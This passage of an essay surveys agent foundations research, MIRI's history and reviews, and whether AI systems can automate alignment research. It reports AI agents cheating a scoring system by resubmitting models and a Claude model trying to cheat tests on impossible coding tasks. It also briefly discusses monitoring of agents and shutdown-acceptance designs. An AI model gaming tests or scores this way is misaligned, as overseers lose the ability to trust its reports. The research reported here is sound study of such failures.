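Suppose the route planner can only narrow the chance of a motorway jam to between 10 and 50 per cent, because traffic depends on thousands of drivers the planner can't model.

| | Expected utility if the chance is 10% | Expected utility if the chance is 50% |
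|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −24 | −40 |
| Back road | −35 | −35 |

The motorway's worst case is −40, so the planner takes the back road. A Bayesian planner that settled on the middle figure of 30 per cent would take the motorway. If the true chance keeps changing with the other drivers' behaviour, the 30 per cent hypothesis is false, but "between 10 and 50 per cent" can remain true.

An agent can start with many hypotheses like this and learn which ones hold, without ever needing a complete description of the world. In favourable settings, the theory guarantees that if one of them is true, the agent's average result will eventually be at least as good as the best result it could be sure of under that hypothesis.

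Learning from evidence can lead an agent to abandon its best plan, as a version of a well-known urn puzzle shows. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent wins if the ball drawn is green. If it isn't, the agent is told so and wins by guessing correctly whether the ball is red or blue. The best plan in advance is to guess blue, which wins if any of the 60 blue or green balls is drawn, a two-thirds chance whatever the mix. But once the agent hears that the ball isn't green, it may reason that there might be no blue balls, while the chance of red is at least a third, and so guess red instead.

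Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching to each distribution a measure of how well the agent would have done in the cases that didn't happen. If there were no blue balls, guessing blue would fail now, but the agent would have had a two-thirds chance of winning with a green ball. When both are counted, guessing blue is still worth two-thirds in the worst case, so the agent sticks to its plan.

### Criticism of infra-Bayesianism, and later results

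David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory as a research fellow, published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023. Even the small examples show two of the theory's weaknesses. First, an agent that prepares for the worst can be too cautious. The route planner, for example, will avoid the motorway until it has evidence that the chance of a jam is below 37.5 per cent. Second, the guarantee about average results assumes that mistakes are recoverable, so it doesn't protect an agent that has to drive onto a bridge to find out whether the bridge is safe.

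Another difficulty arose in infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's 2021 extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. Its hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, including the agent's own. In the original version, an agent could never prefer that a computation *not* run, so if suffering is a computation in a brain, the agent could not want less of it. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without this restriction.

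The work since then looks more like ordinary learning theory. The community post index *Agent foundations*, which is separate from Altair's essay of the same name, lists Kosoy's papers on infra-Bayesian bandits (2024), decision-estimation theory and ambiguous online learning (both 2025), and a three-part series on predicting sequences, whose latest part appeared in September 2026. The two 2025 papers appeared in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, which publishes papers from refereed conferences.

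In ambiguous online learning, a learner may give several possible answers to each question. It makes a mistake if none of them is correct, or if it includes one that the true rule excludes. Kosoy proved that for every class of rules, the best guaranteed limit on a learner's mistakes over *N* questions is either a constant that doesn't depend on *N*, about √*N*, or *N*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

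Specialists with no interest in AI safety can check and use a result like this, which is a gain for a field that often judges the clarity of its own work. But the result is far from showing how to build a machine that does what people want. The mathematics is also a barrier. One sympathetic critic says it would bring him great joy to be among the few people in the world who understand all of it, but he can't see how it will help anyone align an AI system.

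### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it organised a review of five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best, all from the agent foundations agenda. The twelve anonymous reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside experts, according to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

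According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They agreed that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also compared the total output it had reviewed to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

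Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values, and partly because MIRI's research might improve and the grant would bring more people to work on the problem. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date.

Soares called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to the papers. MIRI staff also argued that whether the agenda would help with alignment was a separate question from whether MIRI had made good progress on it. They added that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper they submitted that was written mainly for an academic audience. Critics replied that people already doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work, so it was strange to submit papers that were interesting mainly for the ideas they were leading up to.

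This defence is easier to assess because one of those ideas, logical induction, did arrive. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. An important reason was a very favourable review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy's advisers rated highly. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that such unusual research might turn out to be extremely valuable. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, explaining that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

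The funder was paying for a small chance of a large benefit and had not come to agree with the agenda. Earlier in 2017, the head of its technical AI safety work had published his own assessment of MIRI's "highly reliable agent design", the part of the agenda concerned with logical uncertainty, decision theory and successors. He doubted that the theory would apply to the systems people eventually built, and pointed out that few AI researchers supported it. He thought it was more promising to teach machines to reason by learning from people, though he didn't consider his view final.

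The advisers' condition about deep learning now looks like the most important part of the review. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and deep learning has produced all the leading systems. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, it will probably come from deep learning, the case in which the advisers thought this research would be least useful.

### Different arguments for the same work

Part of the difficulty in judging the programme is that its supporters don't all expect the same benefit. Issa Rice and David Manheim examined this in a 2022 survey, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*. They reviewed published and informal writing, consulted experts, and found four main arguments:

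- Incidental utility: the research will be useful in ways that nobody can plan.
- Deconfusion: it will help people think clearly about advanced AI.
- Precise specification: it will produce a theory exact enough to guide the design of a safe system.
- Prediction: it will help people foresee how advanced systems will behave and go wrong.

Rice and Manheim point out that these arguments make different and partly conflicting claims about where the danger lies, and outline objections to each.

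Logical induction is an excellent result by the standard of the deconfusion argument, because it replaced a vague question with a clear one and answered it. It has achieved little so far by the standard of the argument from precise specification, because nobody can build an agent from it. Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly asked whether the work would reduce risk, whereas Soares's standard at MIRI was deconfusion, so the two sides could accept the same facts about a paper and disagree about its value.

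### MIRI changes course

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. Demski announced his departure in August, in a post called *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

Kosoy, whose work MIRI had helped to fund, gave much the same explanation in an interview with Petillo. She said MIRI had come to believe that dangerous AI was so close that there was no time to develop the theory. She disagreed, expecting such AI to be several decades away. She also thought that even a successful campaign to slow it down would only gain time, and that working on theory would be the most important use of that time.

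MIRI made its decision because of the time available, not because any theorem had turned out to be wrong. But the decision brought the programme's founders close to the conclusion of its 2016 reviewers, that the agenda would probably not produce useful results if advanced AI came soon. Kosoy's reply is sound, since a pause would be more useful if researchers had a theory to finish, but it doesn't help to decide what to do if there is no pause.

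### The groups that remain

Now that MIRI has left the research, the field consists of small groups and individuals. Dovetail, which Altair runs, aims to use foundational mathematics to help people navigate the creation of powerful AI (*Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*). It also runs fellowships for new researchers. Iliad, which organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment, held a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned the meeting for about 35 people and described it in *Announcing* as the third in its series.

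The newest group is AIXI Labs, which Cole Wyeth and his colleague Aram announced in July 2026. It describes risks and safety measures as variants of AIXI, then tries to test the results on agents built from language models. Its aims include strengthening the scientific case that superintelligence would be dangerous, which could support a pause, and turning Michael Cohen's work on cautious versions of AIXI into practical safeguards. The founders think their longer-term purpose resembles MIRI's old one, but they intend to publish more openly because they doubt there is enough time left for their theories to speed up AI development.

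Wyeth is also moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety work, because he now thinks advanced AI may be quite close. He changed his mind partly because his earlier views about the limits of language models did not lead to correct predictions.

AIXI Labs believes that agents which keep learning over long periods become more like AIXI as they get more powerful, though it admits that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. A critic in the discussion below the announcement accepted that one could define a sequence of agents for which this is true, but saw little reason to think it true of the systems companies build. AIXI maximises reward, whereas companies use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want, and keep to training methods under which the signal works reasonably well. The critic suggested studying agents whose task is to work out what a person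 wants. In a separate exchange, about whether the research might make AI more capable, a member of AIXI Labs called language models the best-known approximation of AIXI and said the group was just trying to develop a theory of what they do, which doesn't settle the critic's point about reward.

AIXI Labs has grants from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from a fund called AISTOF. Wyeth also has support from "CG", apparently Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Private donors also contribute. Richard Ngo writes in *ricraz's Shortform* that he has given money to several people whose research discussions he values, and that he is less sceptical about agent foundations conferences than about conferences in general. Resolution, a new organisation formerly called Sequent, has also been recruiting. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that it offered him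 a post in agent foundations but later withdrew the offer because of his political statements rather than his research.

These figures give only a rough idea of the field's size. A conference with 35 places suggests dozens of active researchers, not hundreds, though it can't have included everybody. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists 30 papers in the four areas closest to the original programme: ten under agent foundations, ten under natural abstractions, six under Kosoy's agenda and four on agents that modify themselves or build successors.

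### Castles in the sky

In June 2026 a researcher who had recently started working on agent foundations published *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*. The essay mainly compares the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed his theories of desire in graphs and algebraic symbols. It argues that this notation made Lacan's work look rigorous and could be as enjoyable to work through as a puzzle, but had little predictive power.

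The main example is Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries". Critch begins with everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life. Later he defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the values of those variables, learning about one side gives you no further information about the other. The essayist likes the concept but worries that the definition is far more precise than the idea behind it. He also complains that researchers leave assumptions unstated, and would like them to state their axioms. He adds that labelling a post as speculative can become permission to claim anything.

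Commenters found it hard to see how the essay's one comparison could show both that Critch's definition is too formal and that other work is too loose. One commenter listed researchers who don't write the way the essay describes, including Kosoy, Wentworth and Flint, and asked for examples of people who do. Another thought it better to fail at problems whose solution might help than to succeed at problems that are unlikely to matter. The author replied that he didn't mean to reject agent foundations as such, and agreed that regulation to prevent superintelligence should come before either kind of research.

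The complaint about hidden assumptions fits some of the field's informal writing, but not logical induction or infra-Bayesianism, whose assumptions are explicit and whose proofs anyone with the training can check. A harder criticism came from a commenter who had given a talk on the field at a university in Tokyo. He pointed out that the field's theories are supposed to apply to every agent, so researchers should be able to ask whether Gemini updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian would, or whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction. Researchers have had real systems to examine since 2022, but he had found only papers that put questions to the models. He thought the field was still working mostly on idealised agents from the 2014 agenda, in separate programmes that rarely built on one another. He would be excited by success, or by an explanation of why the mathematics doesn't help.

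Demski's *Research Reflections* (November 2025) gives a more hopeful account of the separate programmes. He recalls that over a decade, he and his research partners tended to start with a common project and then drift apart as each pursued what seemed promising to them. After the 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon, he felt that he and his usual colleagues had begun to arrive at the same ideas. This is one participant's impression of a small circle, many of whom had worked together at MIRI, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

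His current project is also a partial answer to the speaker from Tokyo, since it investigates when people can justifiably trust an AI system. MATS quotes him as arguing that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that nobody yet knows how to complete such an argument. He adds that experience is a less reliable guide with intelligent systems, because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that would otherwise have held.

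## Whether AI systems can speed up this research

MIRI gave up this research because its leaders thought there was too little time to finish it. The field's results have come slowly, but AI systems improved greatly at mathematics in 2026, so whether there is enough time now depends partly on how much of the work they can do. They can already help where somebody can check the result, but there is much less evidence that they can help people find the right definitions.

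### Five tasks and how to check them

Defining an agent involves several kinds of work, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Task | How to check the result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding literature | Read the source | Relevant work that the search didn't find |
| Proving a stated theorem | Have an expert or a computer go through the proof | Whether the theorem matters |
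| Checking a proof | Translate it into a formal language and run a proof checker | A translation that means something else |
| Proposing a definition | Try it on known cases and look for counterexamples | Cases nobody has thought of |
| Judging whether a definition is the right one | Think and argue about it | Mistakes that everyone shares |

The best-known proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, but a person still has to decide whether the statement and definitions express the intended idea. For example, even if Lean verified the good regulator theorem, people could still read too much into its title.

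A reliable check matters more as the number of proposals grows. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proofs and only 10 are correct. A proof checker rejects the other 990, and the researchers lose only some computing time. Now suppose the system produces 1,000 definitions, of which 10 are good, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. They end up with 9 good definitions and about 50 bad ones. If a careful colleague instead brought the same reviewers ten definitions, half of them good, they would accept four or five good ones and usually no bad ones.

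### AI mathematics in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to verify such proofs without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts' feedback suggested that at least five of the proofs were probably correct, but that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

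In May another internal model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians to check, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, which was too many for anyone to give each one that much attention. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results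 from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites *Scientific American*.

Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't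 tell which kinds of question the model is good at.

A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt. OpenAI released one in September with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Later in October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

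Even with these reservations, a system that can produce hundreds of probable results at this price would greatly help anyone in agent foundations who has an exact question. Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory is full of such questions, such as how many mistakes a learner must make on a given class of rules. Altair's agent structure problem isn't ready for this kind of help, because he has yet to define most of its terms and so it can't be stated in Lean.

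Some mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions the model answered, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI systems can pose research questions as well as answer them, though posing a new question about established objects in algebra falls far short of developing a new concept of agency.

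The results also help less if people can't follow them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. This matters a great deal by Soares's standard of deconfusion, though it might not matter to an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI systems can also do research on AI safety when there is a number to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

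Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and continued for up to 48 hours.

The score combined several tests. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

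$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on all three would score 0.4, while one that closed 90 per cent on two and none on the third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult test.

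The agents' best methods for all ten problems also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

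Agent foundations has no comparable score. The closest thing in the field may be the list of seven conditions for a measure of optimisation. A program could check only the first six, so an AI agent could quickly have found a measure that met those six and scored perfectly. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel would still have rejected the measure as uninteresting.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to research that is hard to supervise. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, despite these checks. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

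### What researchers in the field report

In the March 2026 online discussion *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, somebody asked whether anyone was using AI systems in the field, and hoped the systems could search for insights as well as theorems. The fullest answer came from a researcher who works with David Lorell, one of the two developers of natural latents. The researcher said that Lorell tried to give a language model something to do about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything new they were almost always useless, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together.

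The researcher had found AI more useful for programming, and later added that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to speed up their coding dramatically and could quickly write simple experiments, though it had mediocre taste. When someone asked about two newer models, Fable and Sol, one reply called them definite improvements at what earlier models already did fairly well, but said it was still unclear how well they could do new theory.

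This is the experience of a very small group, and they couldn't have tested the model behind OpenAI's October release because the model wasn't public. But their description resembles what experts found in one of the mathematical breakthroughs. According to Scientific American, the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Agent foundations has far fewer established results to combine than mathematics does, and it may need a concept that isn't in the literature at all.

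AI help has nonetheless started to appear in published work. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Richard Ngo mentored, states that its mathematics was developed "with substantial AI assistance". It studies how people can get stuck in bad patterns with their own future selves, even when they value the future consistently. An earlier post by the same author presented a toy model of self-sabotage, so the AI was helping to develop an existing idea. This one example can't show how much faster the work went with AI.

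### Nesov's case for unfinished research

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that research can be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it in time. AI systems may eventually do much of the work on alignment, and people can direct that work more effectively if they already understand the line of research fairly well. Without partly developed agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov thinks this applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, because work on the internals of language models may produce useful results sooner anyway.

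The argument can hold even if advanced AI is unlikely to be decades away, but it requires a period in which AI systems are capable enough to finish the research and people can still direct them. One commenter objected that the AI available then would itself be misaligned and untrustworthy.

In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI systems also have to be assigned to the research. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research direction, they are unlikely to spend computing power on it. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should focus on gaining credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Wentworth replied that no company stays far ahead for long, so outsiders can use the public models for their own research. Others answered that companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves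 or stop selling their best models. The October release gives this worry some support, since the model was working on thousands of problems inside OpenAI while outside researchers had no access to it.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines reduce the value of such research by a factor of ten. The research takes time away from work on current systems or on policy. If the theory is wrong, it might also lead future AI systems to build on bad ideas. He suspected that researchers are drawn to Nesov's argument partly because it justifies what they were already doing.

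The August study bears on Nesov's premise about human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence against Nesov's premise, although the agents in every run had read the same survey of human research. When the researchers removed the survey in a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. So earlier human work may have helped the agents even though giving them a starting idea didn't. The agents could also use a score to decide when to abandon a bad idea. In agent foundations they would have to rely on somebody's judgement, which makes Nesov's argument more important but also riskier to rely on.

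### Whether people would recognise a good answer

Handing this research to AI systems works only if people can tell good results from bad ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some results by whether a number went up, and they can check what he calls normal science with experiments or mathematical proof. They can evaluate conceptual research, like much of philosophy, only by thinking and arguing, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement this way.

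Carlsmith classes attempts to formalise agency and logical uncertainty, such as *Discovering Agents* and *Logical Induction*, as conceptual research. This seems right for the choice of definitions, but the theorems in *Logical Induction* belong in his second category, since anyone with the training can check them. Researchers can still dispute whether a market that no efficient trader can exploit is the right model of good reasoning.

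Carlsmith considers the reply that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must already believe that people can recognise a solution. He answers that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but may lack such evidence about an AI system. People also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers and MIRI's staff did in 2016. An AI system trained to satisfy one side might well have disappointed the other.

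*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that research done by AI could mislead people even if the AI isn't trying to. Training a system on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. In the example of the 1,000 definitions, reviewers would then accept more than 5 per cent of the bad ones. Asking several systems for a second opinion may not help much, because systems with similar training can make the same mistakes.

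Bowkis and colleagues also report that models behave worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. This is a particular concern in agent foundations, where researchers keep finding that their requirements conflict. A model asked for a measure that meets all seven conditions should answer that there may not be one, but it could instead produce something that looks convincing.

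Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks AI systems could first automate the experimental part of alignment research, then run experiments on ways of helping people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with an AI's help. They could also keep recent results out of a model's training data and see whether non-specialists could use the model to reproduce them.

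Agent foundations could supply good material for such tests. Utility indifference looked like a reasonable way to make an agent accept shutdown until somebody thought of cases like the unconnected crane. Researchers could give people a new design with a similar flaw, have two AI systems debate it, and see how often the people found the problem. The design would have to be new because the old ones are probably in current models' training data. Success would show that people can recognise a known kind of failure with help, but not that they could recognise a correct definition.

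A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that, however hard people try, it may be easier to automate the work that makes AI more powerful than the work that makes it safe. Companies can ultimately judge research that makes AI more capable by objective measures such as revenue, and they can usually recover from failures. But people have to rely on their own fallible judgement to evaluate alignment research.

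If so, anyone who accepts Nesov's argument should be selective about what to prepare. One reader of his post concluded that, if AI assistance is coming soon, the priorities are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it will work. Corrigibility research already has some of this, including a list of desiderata and cases in which earlier designs failed. An AI system could propose thousands of new designs and test each against the crane and coin cases. People would still have to decide whether the list of desiderata was right, and they have been changing it since 2015.
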